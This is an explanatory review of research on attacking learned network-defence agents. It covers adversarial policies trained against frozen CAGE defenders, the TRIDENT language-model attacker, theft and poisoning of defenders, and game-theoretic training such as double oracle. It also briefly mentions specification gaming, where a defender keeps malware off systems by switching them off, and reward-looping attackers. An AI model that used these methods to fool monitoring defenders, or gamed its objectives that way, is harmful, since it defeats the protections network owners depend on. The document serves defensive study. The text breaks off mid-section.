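# Attacks on Learned Defensive Agents and the Difficulty of Upgrading Them

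## What is a learned defensive agent, and what would an attacker want from it?

A learned defensive agent, or learned defender, is software that protects a computer network using behaviour it learned in training, whereas older tools follow rules that people wrote. Some learned defenders only raise an alarm, while others act on the network by disconnecting a machine, deleting a malicious process, or wiping a host and reinstalling it from a clean copy. All of them monitor the network through its telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and measurements its machines and sensors produce.

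The main argument for letting software respond to attacks as well as detect them is speed. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HermeticWiper, a destructive program that Russia launched against Ukrainian computers the evening before its invasion of February 2022. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and supplied signatures to identify it, yet it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

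A learned defender is also one more program that an attacker can study, mislead, corrupt or steal. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer, so nobody can find out where it will fail simply by reading them.

### Detectors, response agents and language-model agents

A detector uses patterns learned from its training examples to score how suspicious a file or a record of network traffic looks. It raises an alert or blocks the item when the score crosses a threshold. Most of the research has focused on detection. In their literature review, Lohn and colleagues found five times as many applications in detection as in response.

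A reinforcement-learning agent chooses how to respond to an intrusion. It follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. Developers train the policy by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, because they can't let a half-trained agent act on a company's live network.

A language-model agent reads alerts and logs as text and writes a recommendation, or a command for another tool to carry out. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) uses such models to defend a simulated network, where a team of agents must keep services running for simulated users, some of whom fall for phishing and let the attacker in. Unlike other kinds of defender, a language-model agent reads text that may come partly from the attacker.

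The three differ in the consequences of a mistake. A detector's mistake produces a wrong label, which a person may still catch, while an agent's mistake can take a working server offline. A response agent also typically acts on alerts from upstream detectors, so an attacker who fools the detector also misleads the agent.

### One step of CAGE Challenge 2

Much of the evidence about response agents comes from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run in a simulator called CybORG. The second ran from April to July 2022, according to *Call for Submissions* (2022) by the CAGE working group of TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. This second challenge is small enough to follow one move at a time.

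The network belongs to a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five ordinary user machines, and the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's host. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory can't run without. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules on behalf of the organisers. The attacker starts each game with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To do real damage, the attacker has to discover other hosts, identify their services, exploit a weakness in one of them, escalate its privileges to root, and repeat this until it reaches the operational server. There it can take an action called Impact, which disrupts the factory's work.

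In each step the attacker and the defender take one action apiece. The defender has these:

- Monitor sweeps the whole network for suspicious connections and processes.
- Analyse looks closely at one host.
- Decoy sets up a fake service on one host to trap or delay the attacker.
- Remove clears the attacker off a host, but only if it has not yet reached root.
- Restore returns a host to a clean state whatever the attacker holds there, at the price of interrupting its work.

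Kiely and colleagues list eight decoy types (other papers count seven). Together with Analyse, Remove and Restore, these give the agent 11 possible actions on each of 13 hosts. It can also choose Monitor or do nothing, for a total of 145 actions.

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond CAGE* that the defender sees a string of bits, with a fixed set for each host. Simulated users generate false alarms in this string, and some intrusions trigger no alarm. The defender must therefore act on signals that depend on the network's true state but don't reveal it, a condition called partial observability. In the formal model of the challenge by Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, the defender sees the activity at each host, and only the Analyse action shows the host's real condition instead.

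The defender has little time to investigate. Suppose an alert appears on an enterprise server. If the attacker has just exploited the server and does not yet have root, Remove will clear the intrusion without a penalty. If a user's harmless activity caused the alert, Remove wastes the turn. Analyse would show which case it is, but it also takes the turn. Privilege escalation never fails in this simulator, so by the next step the attacker may have root, and then only Restore will work.

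After each step the simulator computes a reward, which is always zero or negative:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts held − 1) − (servers held) − (1 if the defender used Restore) − (10 if Impact succeeded)

"Held" means that the attacker has root there, and the −1 excludes its permanent foothold. Suppose the attacker holds the foothold, a second user machine and one enterprise server. If the defender does nothing, it loses 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 points this turn and every later turn. If it restores the server, it also loses 1.1 this turn (0.1 for the user machine and 1 for the Restore), but only 0.1 on the next. If the attacker also gets root on the operational server and uses Impact, the defender loses 0.1 + 2 + 10 = 12.1 in a single turn. Restoring the user machine is less clearly worthwhile. It saves 0.1 a turn, so it takes ten turns to make up for the Restore penalty, unless the attacker would otherwise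 have used that machine to get further in.

The agent learns these trade-offs in training; developers don't program them in. It plays many games, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions followed by a better total reward become more likely. In the winning entry's code, Lohn and colleagues found one such adjustment for every 20,000 steps of play. When the scores stop improving or time runs out, the developers freeze the policy and submit it.

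In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that only certain exploits reliably trigger the simulator's penalty, that some of the defender's actions do not work as described, and that observations on certain hosts often miss an intrusion. The worked example above follows the published rules, so it may not match every game. A policy trained in the simulator may also have learned its bugs along with the task.

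### The two scripted attackers

An agent trained this way learns to beat whatever it trains against, and in CAGE 2 that means two short programs. B-line knows the layout of the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander knows nothing of the layout, so it explores, and it tries to take every host in one subnet before it moves to the next. (A third attacker, Sleep, does nothing, and serves to check that a defender can tell when there is no threat.) The scores that Wolk and colleagues report, which are averages per game with zero as a perfect defence, show how differently the two behave:

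| Defender | B-line, 30 steps | Meander, 30 steps | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −218.65 | −39.31 | −1134.03 | −972.43 |
| Acts at random | −154.06 | −33.43 | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| Uses only Restore | −58.33 | −44.29 | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Organisers' trained baseline | −8.75 | −7.31 | −30.19 | −22.21 |
| Wolk and colleagues' ensemble | −3.44 | −6.46 | −11.5 | −19.45 |

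Training clearly works on this task. The ensemble, a set of separately trained policies that vote on each action, took second place in the competition and loses about one hundredth as much as an undefended network does to B-line over 100 steps. The table also shows that over 30 steps against Meander, the defender that uses only Restore does worse than one that does nothing, because Meander is still moving among low-value user machines and the Restores lose the defender more than the intrusion does.

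Both opponents, B-line and Meander, are fixed attackers, meaning scripts that do not change their behaviour in response to the defender. Network defence is usually described as a game between two sides, as in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024). In a game, the opponent to worry about is one who plays a best response, the strategy that does best against the one the other side is actually using. B-line and Meander would be best responses to a particular defender only by accident. A score in the table therefore measures how well a policy handles two known scripts, not what an attacker would achieve after studying the policy.

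### What is in service

Trained detectors are now ordinary products. Lohn and colleagues describe governments and security firms that had invested in AI-powered intrusion monitoring for years before the attack on Ukraine. Vendors also sell language-model assistants that summarise alerts and suggest next steps to analysts.

In 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) still knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning when they wrote *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of a later challenge in the series. They could have missed a system whose owner hasn't disclosed it, and Lohn and colleagues complain that vendors' concern for their intellectual property makes it hard to see how existing products work. But the two accounts agree, and both come from people who follow the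 field closely.

Companies already automate some responses with playbooks, hand-written procedures that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears, without human involvement. A learned policy would replace the hand-written rules for when to take these actions. Attacks on detectors and language-model assistants can affect products that people rely on today, but nearly everything known about attacks on reinforcement-learned responders comes from simulators or small test networks.

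### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most obvious aim is to avoid detection. Against a detector, this means getting a harmless score for a malicious file or connection. Against a response agent, the attacker can succeed even if its activity is seen, as long as that activity looks like the false alarms ordinary users cause or the agent responds a turn too late.

An attacker may also want the defender to harm its own network. Every strong response does some harm whether or not there was an intrusion, and CAGE 2 accounts for this by deducting one point for each Restore. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* explains that defenders in the fourth challenge lose points when blocked traffic or a host under restoration keeps users from their work. An attacker who can provoke a defender into blocking or wiping healthy machines can therefore disrupt them without having to break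 into them. A badly chosen goal makes this easier. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent told only to keep malware off all systems could succeed by switching the systems off.

Exhaustion is less discussed in this literature, but the design of the CAGE 2 game suggests how it would work. The defender has one action per step for 13 hosts, so whenever it spends a step analysing a harmless alert, the attacker moves freely somewhere else. A defender on a real network would have other limits, such as its computing power and the patience of the analysts who check its alerts. Only measurement can show how quickly a flood of false leads would wear it down.

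Finally, the attacker may want a copy of the agent. With a copy, it can practice in private as often as it likes, then use on the real network only a method that has already worked on the copy. Current agents would be easy to steal because they are small. Lohn and colleagues count a total of 20,938 parameters in the networks of the winning CAGE 2 entry, which would take up less space than many photographs, about 84 kilobytes at the usual four bytes per parameter.

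### What the attacker may know or touch

What an attacker can achieve depends on its access. Every intruder has some influence over the defender's inputs, because its actions on the network affect what the telemetry records. Even with no other access, it can act, watch which machines the defender isolates or restores, and adjust. An intruder that has taken over a host or sensor can also falsify what that machine reports.

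Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which input would change its output. An attacker could do this to the winning CAGE 2 entry without stealing anything, because its code is public. A commercial product reveals much less, so a white-box result from the simulator shows what a very well-informed attacker could do and probably overstates what most attackers can.

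Access to training lets an attacker act earlier and with longer-lasting effect. Palmer and colleagues list poisoning, the corruption of the data or experience from which a model learns, among the known threats to machine learning in general. A poisoned defender can go into service with the fault already in it. The risk returns with updates. Networks change, so a deployed defender will need retraining or a new model from time to time, and anyone who can tamper with that process can alter a defender that its owner has already tested and come to trust.

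Lohn and colleagues were early in arguing that the defender itself therefore needs defending. They discuss the problem under the heading "Securing the securers" in a joint report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. If better defenders turn out to need realistic opponents in training, they argue, developers will end up building capable offensive agents, which someone must guard or delete because they could do serious harm if they leaked. The defenders also need guarding, for strategic and economic reasons. If they run on the machines they protect, an intruder can probably steal and reverse-engineer them, but moving them to a remote data centre exposes the link between them and those machines. Even without stealing a defender, a skilful attacker can shape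 the data it takes in so that it makes a wrong decision of the attacker's choosing. Lohn and colleagues regard this last weakness as common to advanced AI systems, and want developers to address it at every stage from design to maintenance.

The report is based on literature reviews, 23 expert interviews and some experiments with existing training code, but none of this work involved attacking a defender. Its claims about manipulated inputs rely on work about other AI systems, including agents that play simulated games, and no fielded response agent was available to examine in 2023. The report's case is therefore a forecast based on how such systems fail elsewhere. The forecast is reasonable, but experiments on network defenders are needed to show whether an attacker can do these things to one and what resources that would take.

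## Can an attacker beat a learned defender with ordinary moves?

Some of those experiments now exist, though only in simulators. In the ones below, the attacker does not tamper with the defender's software, sensors or training data. It scans, exploits and escalates within the rules of the game, and its only advantage is that it has practised against the defender it will face. An attacker's policy trained to beat a particular frozen opponent using only legal moves is called an adversarial policy. The method comes from *Adversarial Policies* (2019) by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, who tried it on simulated robots.

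### Training against a frozen defender

What happens in one step of a game like CAGE 2 depends on the state of the network (s), the attacker's action (a) and the defender's action (d). Write T(s′ | s, a, d) for the probability that the network then ends up in state s′. While the defender is still learning, its choice of action in a given state keeps changing, so whatever the attacker has worked out about it soon goes out of date. Once the developers freeze the policy, the defender chooses each action with a fixed probability π(d | s), and the attacker can average over those choices:

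P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(d | s) × T(s′ | s, a, d), summed over every defender action d

In P, the defender has become part of the environment and is no longer a separate player. Suppose an attacker has just exploited an enterprise server, and the frozen defender responds with Remove 60% of the time, Restore 20% of the time, and an action on some other host the rest of the time. The attacker then loses the server 80% of the time. It can learn this rate by playing the situation often enough, just as it would learn the failure rate of an unreliable exploit, and it can then look for moves that improve its odds.

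The attacker then trains as a defender does, but is rewarded for achieving its own goal. The learning algorithm never needs the defender's weights, because the result of each action already reflects the defender's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues assume that the attacker can play against its victim as often as it likes and that the victim stays the same. They support the second assumption by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

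The same procedure gives a rough measure of a defender's weakness. This weakness is called exploitability, and it is how much an attacker gains by switching from its present strategy to a best response against the defender. Computing the best response is usually infeasible in a large game, but exploitability is at least as large as the gain any attacker achieves. An attacker that does badly is little evidence that the defender is strong, since a better attacker may exist.

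An attacker can usually find a weakness because a neural network produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike any it met in training. Training corrects the network only in situations that come up, and two scripted attackers create a narrow set of them, so the defender's actions in other situations go uncorrected. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of these attacks when the attacker sees only part of the scene, traces the problem to self-play, in which a policy trains against versions of itself. In a two-sided contest, self-play would leave nothing to exploit if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by switching. But finding or even approximating an equilibrium is computationally hard in general. The usual CAGE defender starts further from an equilibrium because it trains only against scripts.

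### The robot experiments

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that another team had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Their own attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell into contorted positions on the ground, and the runner toppled over without being touched. The researchers then fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position, so that it could not see the blocker's movements. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning through what the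 runner saw, not by blocking well.

Behaving strangely was usually not enough to beat the victim. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the runner and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The adversarial policies came from a search for the particular strange behaviour that made the victim fail.

The results were also uneven. In sumo a player that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly when the wrestlers had simpler four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes (24 numbers for the humanoid's joints,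 15 for the four-legged body's).

By that reasoning, a CAGE 2 defender could be hard to beat, because it observes the attacker only through a few bits per host. The attack method worked against robots, and Wang and colleagues later used it to beat the leading Go program, but neither result shows whether it would work against a CAGE 2 defender.

### Diverting a CAGE 2 defender

Meijer's master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *The Art of Digital Deception* (2024), applied the method to CAGE 2. She trained her own defender for four million steps against B-line and Meander, with simulated users active on the network. In training she raised the penalty for Restore from 1 to 5, because an earlier version had restored hosts in nearly half its moves. The finished defender was a middling opponent, scoring close to the twelfth-placed entry in the original competition.

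At first, the attacker could not learn which actions were valid because the trained defender kept undoing them. Meijer therefore trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored, until it could reliably carry out Impact within 25 steps. Against the trained defender, this version never got beyond the user subnet, probably because it had no experience of decoys. She then trained it for another two million steps against the frozen defender.

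Her choice of reward caused more trouble. When she gave the attacker a point for every point the defender lost, as earlier work usually did, the attacker did not succeed. Under other schemes the attacker often settled into a loop in which it took a host, lost it to Restore and took it again, collecting points each time without getting nearer to the operational server. Meijer treated the loop as a failure and remarked that it resembled a denial-of-service attack. It would have served an attacker that wanted to make the defender disrupt its own network. She broke the loop by raising the reward for Impact from 10 to 25 and adding small bonuses for scanning and exploiting the operational server.

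Each result below comes from 1,000 games of 100 steps:

| Attacker | Defender's average score | Games in which attacker got root on the operational server | Games in which defender prevented Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial policy | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The adversarial policy took control of the operational server in almost every game but disrupted the factory in only about four games out of ten, a rate that Meijer calls "lower than hoped for". When it failed, the defender had usually used Restore in the same step in which the attacker tried to use Impact. Longer games helped the attacker. The defender prevented Impact in 49.4% of 150-step games.

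Meijer looked at sample games to see how the attacker got past the defender. When the attacker held an enterprise server it needed, it sometimes went back and escalated its privileges on a user machine. The defender tended to respond there, which gave the attacker another step on the server. The attacker also learned that it could reach the operational server from any enterprise host it controlled, whereas the scripted attackers attack only from the host where they found the server's address.

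These moves could plausibly be deceptive, but the thesis does not establish that they are. Meijer found it hard to tell during training whether an odd move was a trick or a mistake, and about 7% of the finished attacker's actions were invalid. She did not hide selected activity from the defender, as Gleave and colleagues did with the runner, so the attacker may have won partly by being more flexible and persistent than the scripts. The first version's failure is more informative, because that version could take an undefended network quickly but made no progress against this defender. The later training therefore made the difference, whether it taught the attacker about this policy in particular or about decoys in general.

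The thesis also covers just one defender, which Meijer built herself, and she leaves the competition's winning entries to future work. (*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trains attackers against two CAGE 2 defenders, but gives them actions that the original game lacks.)

### Trident

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, August 2026) attacked defenders built by other teams. Four came from CAGE Challenge 4, in which five defending agents share a military network whose hosts and services change from game to game. GNN represents the network as a graph of connected machines. HMARL3 and HMARL4 divide the work into sub-tasks, and a higher-level controller chooses among them. MARL consists of agents that each learned from their own local view. The fifth defender, a single agent trained with the common algorithm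 PPO (proximal policy optimisation), protects 15 hosts in a different simulator, CyberWheel.

Trident uses language models to write an attacking program, which then plays the whole game without further help from them. One round of training goes as follows:

1. A summariser takes the log of an earlier game against the defender, keeps milestones such as successful exploits, samples from the failures and condenses the rest. It combines hand-written rules with a frozen language model of 14 billion parameters.
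2. A planner, a model of 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes a strategy. This is the only part that learns.
3. A coder, another frozen model, turns the strategy into a program. If the program crashes in a quick check, the coder gets up to three attempts to repair it.
4. A sandbox runs the program against the frozen defender for a full game and returns the log, from which a parser calculates a reward.

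The planner writes eight strategies for each summary. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each strategy's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the strategies that come out above zero more likely.

In CAGE 4, the program adjusts only the standard scripted attacker's action probabilities, host priorities and processing of observations. In CyberWheel, it changes only the choice of the next target. The script still carries out the individual moves, and the reward heavily penalizes any attempt to read information that the simulator hides from attackers.

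For a program that runs properly in CAGE 4, the reward is:

reward = 0.05 × scans + 0.1 × user-level intrusions + 0.3 × root-level intrusions + 0.2 × impacts + 2 × (all of these milestones ÷ steps) − 0.1 × failed exploits − 0.05 × invalid actions

For example, an attacker that achieves 20 scans, 10 user-level intrusions, 5 root-level intrusions and 5 impacts in 500 steps, with 10 failed exploits, earns 4.5 for the milestones and 0.16 for efficiency, and loses 1 for the failures, for a total of 3.66. The calculation does not use the defender's score, so the attacker can learn from its own successes without knowing how the defender is scored. In CAGE 4, the attacker's and defender's scores still had a strong negative correlation, between −0.87 and −0.94.

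Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner for each defender and tested it over three runs, each of 500 games in CAGE 4 or 188 in CyberWheel. They compared it with the standard script, with the same planner before any training, and with an attacker that learned to choose individual moves by PPO. The table gives the defender's average score against each:

| Defender | Standard script | Untrained planner | PPO attacker | Trident | Fall from script to Trident |
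|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −202 | −499 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −598 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −1,701 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −436 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel PPO | 4,575 | 2,108 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

The headline result is that the four CAGE 4 defenders' scores fell by an average of 628%. A fall can exceed 100% because the scores are penalties, and the percentage is the added penalty divided by the original one. For GNN, this is (2,083.68 − 202.34) ÷ 202.34, which is about 9.3, or 930%. On average, the defenders' penalties grew to about 7.3 times their original size.

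The 628% figure depends heavily on how well each defender did against the script. HMARL4 finished with the worst score of the four but had the smallest percentage increase, because it was already losing 941 points to the script. Adding up the four defenders' penalties before comparing them gives an increase of 376%. The damage is large by either calculation, but 628% does not measure how many more machines were compromised.

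The CyberWheel score is positive, so a 99% fall means the defender lost almost all of it. But the score mainly reflects the defender's success with decoys, and doesn't show how many real servers the attacker disrupted. Trident learned to abandon a host after repeated failures suggested it was a decoy, and this alone would remove much of the defender's reward. It learned this only after the researchers added a penalty for touching decoys. Without the penalty, both sides' rewards rose together, because the simulator rewarded the attacker for hitting decoys and the defender for luring it to them.

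The PPO attacker is a useful check on the method. It trained for four million steps against each defender, more than three times as many as Trident used in CAGE 4. It did slightly better than Trident in CyberWheel, but HMARL4 lost only a third as many points to it as to the untrained script. HMARL4 also did slightly better against GPT-4o, a 2024 model used as another untrained planner, than against the script. Someone who tested HMARL4 with only these attackers might have concluded that adaptive attackers, which search for or learn behaviour that works against a particular defender, posed little threat to it.

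HMARL3 can also do worse than it did in Trident's main result. The researchers removed parts of Trident in turn and repeated the attack. Without the efficiency bonus, the defender's average score was −836, close to the −850 against the full system, but the three runs varied more. When the coder could not repair its programs, the average was −915, with runs of −646, −741 and −1,358. Masukawa and colleagues conclude that the repair loop makes training dependable, which is fair, though three runs are few. The −1,358 run also shows that an attack about 60% more damaging than the one they report was possible.

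It is unclear how much of this damage comes from weaknesses specific to each defender. Prioritizing hosts already under control and avoiding likely decoys are sensible tactics against almost any defender. Masukawa and colleagues do not report how an attacker trained against one defender performs against another, which would help show whether the attacker is better in general or only fitted to the defender it trained against. They also built the prompts, log parsers and rewards by hand for these two simulators, so the system would need rebuilding before it could attack anything else.

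### Where would the practice come from?

All this training depends on a target that the attacker can fight repeatedly. Trident's CAGE 4 attackers each needed about 1.2 million steps, or 2,400 full games. Meijer's needed two million steps against the frozen defender, or 20,000 games. A simulator allows this because it resets the network after each game and nobody investigates the attack. On a company's live network, an intruder who reached the operational server and lost it would probably not get a second try under the same conditions.

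Time is also an obstacle. The test network in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which runs real software in a cloud, checks for changes at intervals of just under ten seconds. At ten seconds a step, 1.2 million steps would take 139 days of continuous intrusion. The objection is therefore strong against training one of these attackers from scratch on a live target.

But an attacker can practise elsewhere. Meijer considers a defender sold as a product that customers install without retraining. An attacker could buy the product, or steal the model from one customer, and rehearse on that copy. Freezing the policy makes this easier, because the attacker later faces the same defender it practised on. An attacker that can only watch the defender might train an imitation of it. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) built imitations of reinforcement-learned policies starting from only 1,000 to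 5,000 recorded demonstrations.

An attacker with a copy of the defender can see how it responds, but also needs a network for it to defend. Researchers use public simulators such as CybORG. For a real target, the attacker would have to model a network that it knows only in part. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) identifies this difficulty for attacking agents moved from simulators to real networks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) also warns that agents can learn quirks of a simulator and then behave poorly and unpredictably outside it. An attack that depends on such a quirk in the attacker's model would fail on the real network.

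The defender's developers face the same gap. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) explains that training on virtual machines takes too long, so developers train the agent in a simulator and then move it to the target system. If a defender learned a bad habit in the simulator and kept it after deployment, an attacker practising in the same simulator could find it. These experiments have not tested whether the attacker could then exploit it on the real network.

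An attacker may also benefit somewhat from practising on a similar defender. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), simulated people who had learned to hinder one robot could also hinder robots trained separately. In one case, they did more harm to a separately trained robot than an opponent trained directly against it. *SUB-PLAY*, by contrast, describes adversarial policies as highly targeted, giving up general strength to exploit one victim. Neither study involves a computer network. Testing Trident's attackers against other defenders would give the most direct evidence, but that test is missing.

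Trident's planner increased the CAGE 4 defenders' penalties by 183% on average, although its model had received no training against them, which suggests that an attacker could do considerable damage with far less practice. The planner still worked from logs of earlier games against the defender, and the researchers had refined its prompts over many trials in these simulators. They also left out the games in which its attacking program crashed, so its average is better than an attacker with a single attempt could expect.

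## What goes wrong when training underestimates the adversary?

The usual CAGE defender trains only against scripts, so its developers have in effect assumed that real attackers will behave like those scripts. That is one of four mistakes that can leave an attack out of a defender's training:

- Too few strategies: the simulator would allow the attack, but no opponent in training uses it.
- Too few actions: the attack depends on a move that the simulator doesn't contain.
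- Wrong goals: the developers know the attack is possible, but expect nobody to want what it achieves.
- A poor learner: the developers train against an opponent that learns, but it never discovers the attack.

In each case the defender is deployed without having trained against the attack, but the remedies differ. For example, adding more opponents to training doesn't help if the simulator lacks the action the attacker uses.

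### Three defences and a missing attack

Suppose a developer has three defences, D1, D2 and D3, and there are three possible attacks. The table gives the points that the defender loses in each pairing:

| Defence | Attack A1 | Attack A2 | Attack A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| D2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| D3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side loses, the other gains. The developer knows only about A1 and A2. A defender that always used D1 would soon meet A2 and lose 8. If it tosses a coin between D1 and D2 instead, it loses (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4 on average to either attack. D3 would lose 5, so training discards it.

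If the attacker also tosses a coin between A1 and A2, the two sides are at a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching. Equilibrium play is attractive for security because, in a zero-sum game, it guarantees a limit on the defender's average loss. Here that limit is 4, whichever attack the defender meets and even if the attacker knows the odds of the coin. But the guarantee covers only the attacks in the game that the developer solved.

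A3 was not in that game, and D1 and D2 each lose 12 points to it. An attacker that switches to A3 raises its winnings from 4 to 12, so the fielded mix has an exploitability of 8. The developer, who could test only with A1 and A2, would have measured an exploitability of zero.

How much this matters depends on how often A3 turns up. If a share x of attacks use A3 and the rest divide evenly between A1 and A2, the mix of D1 and D2 loses on average:

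4 × (1 − x) + 12 × x = 4 + 8x

D3 always loses 5. The mix also loses 5 at x = 1/8, so D3 is better once A3 makes up more than one attack in eight. The mix loses 4.4 if A3 is one attack in twenty, which is still better than D3, but 6 if A3 is one in four.

### How an attack goes missing

It is easy to leave out strategies, because someone has to write each scripted opponent. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises a research programme funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The programme's projects typically used no more than five network layouts or attackers, and the defenders overfitted, doing well in the cases they had trained on and worse in others.

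Training a specialist for each known attacker doesn't remove the problem. The winner of the first CAGE challenge, as Wolk and colleagues describe it, trained one policy against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a third policy to choose between them. The third policy still has only those two specialists to choose from when an attacker resembles neither script.

Missing actions are harder to deal with, because no opponent can learn a move that the simulator lacks. A real attacker may hold a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the defender doesn't yet know about. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator that includes this ignorance. Both sides know which exploits could exist and how likely each is, but only the attacker knows which one it holds. The defender learns which one when the attacker uses it.

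In one experiment, Lanier and Vorobeychik spread ten zero-day flaws over ten devices and varied how many possible exploits the attacker's single zero-day could be drawn from. As that number rose, the attacker did worse, because each exploit worked on fewer devices. When the number of flaws rose too, the attacker did better. Telling the defender about one of the possible exploits helped it most when there were few possibilities. The method therefore lets a defender prepare for an attack such as A3 without knowing its details, but only if the developers included that kind of attack among the possibilities.

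Developers use their beliefs about attackers' goals to decide which attacks are worth training against. Suppose A3 destroys data and earns the attacker nothing. A developer who expects only thieves might leave A3 out of training, and the defender would then lose 12 to a saboteur. CAGE 2 also has an attacker goal built into its scoring. The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn that an attacker holds one extra user machine, so a trained defender may learn to tolerate the intrusion. This makes sense if the attacker is heading for the operational server, but not if it came to read that user's files.

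In one project that Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe, researchers worked with security staff at a national telecoms company to write different goals for a learned attacker. Some attackers had to reach a target quickly or by a stealthy path, while others had to spread widely or stay hidden. This range of goals keeps the defender from depending on a single guess about what attackers want, though an attacker can pretend to have a goal while the defender is learning.

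In the same project, one attacker learned poorly. It was supposed to reach its target as fast as possible but got stuck repeating the same action. The researchers fixed this by making the learning algorithm's adjustments smaller as training went on. A stuck attacker is easy to spot from its moves but not from the defender's score, because even a bad defender scores well against a weak opponent.

### The double oracle algorithm

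The double oracle algorithm deals with missing strategies by making each side search for them. An oracle, in this context, is any procedure that returns a best response. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, set out three steps:

1. Give each side a small set of strategies, and find an equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets.
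2. Find each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, searching every strategy in the full game.
3. If either best response is new, add it to that side's set and return to the first step. If neither is, stop.

In the worked example, the algorithm could start where the developer stopped, with D1 and D2 in the defender's set and A1 and A2 in the attacker's. At equilibrium, each player chooses between its two strategies by coin toss, and the defender loses 4. The attacker's oracle then searches all three attacks and finds that A3 would win 12, so A3 joins the attacker's set. The defender's oracle finds nothing that loses less than 4 to an even mix of A1 and A2, so the defender's set stays the same.

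In the second round, the attacker uses only A3, because it does more damage than A1 or A2 against both of the defender's strategies. The defender's oracle finds D3, which cuts the loss from 12 to 5. In the third round, the defender always uses D3 and loses 5, and no attack does better. The attacker uses A3 often enough that the defender gains nothing by switching to D1 or D2. Neither oracle finds an improvement, so the algorithm stops. The final defender loses one point more than the original to A1 and A2, and seven points less to A3.

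If the number of strategies is finite and the best responses are exact, the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. It must stop eventually, because it continues only if a round adds a new strategy, and there are a finite number to add. It stops when neither side has a better strategy anywhere in the full game, which is what equilibrium means.

The exact search is the difficult part. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applies double oracle to defenders that keep changing their network's configuration, and explains that each side has a finite number of policies, but far too many to check one by one. In CAGE 2, a defender with 145 actions a step has about 10^65 possible sequences of 30 actions, even before it varies them according to what it observes.

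### What learned best responses give up

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep the loop of the double oracle algorithm but replace the exact search for a best response with reinforcement learning. Each strategy is a complete trained policy. PSRO freezes the opponent's current mix of policies and trains a new policy against it, much as Meijer trained her attacker against a frozen defender. It repeats this for both sides, so the defender also learns to respond to each new attacker.

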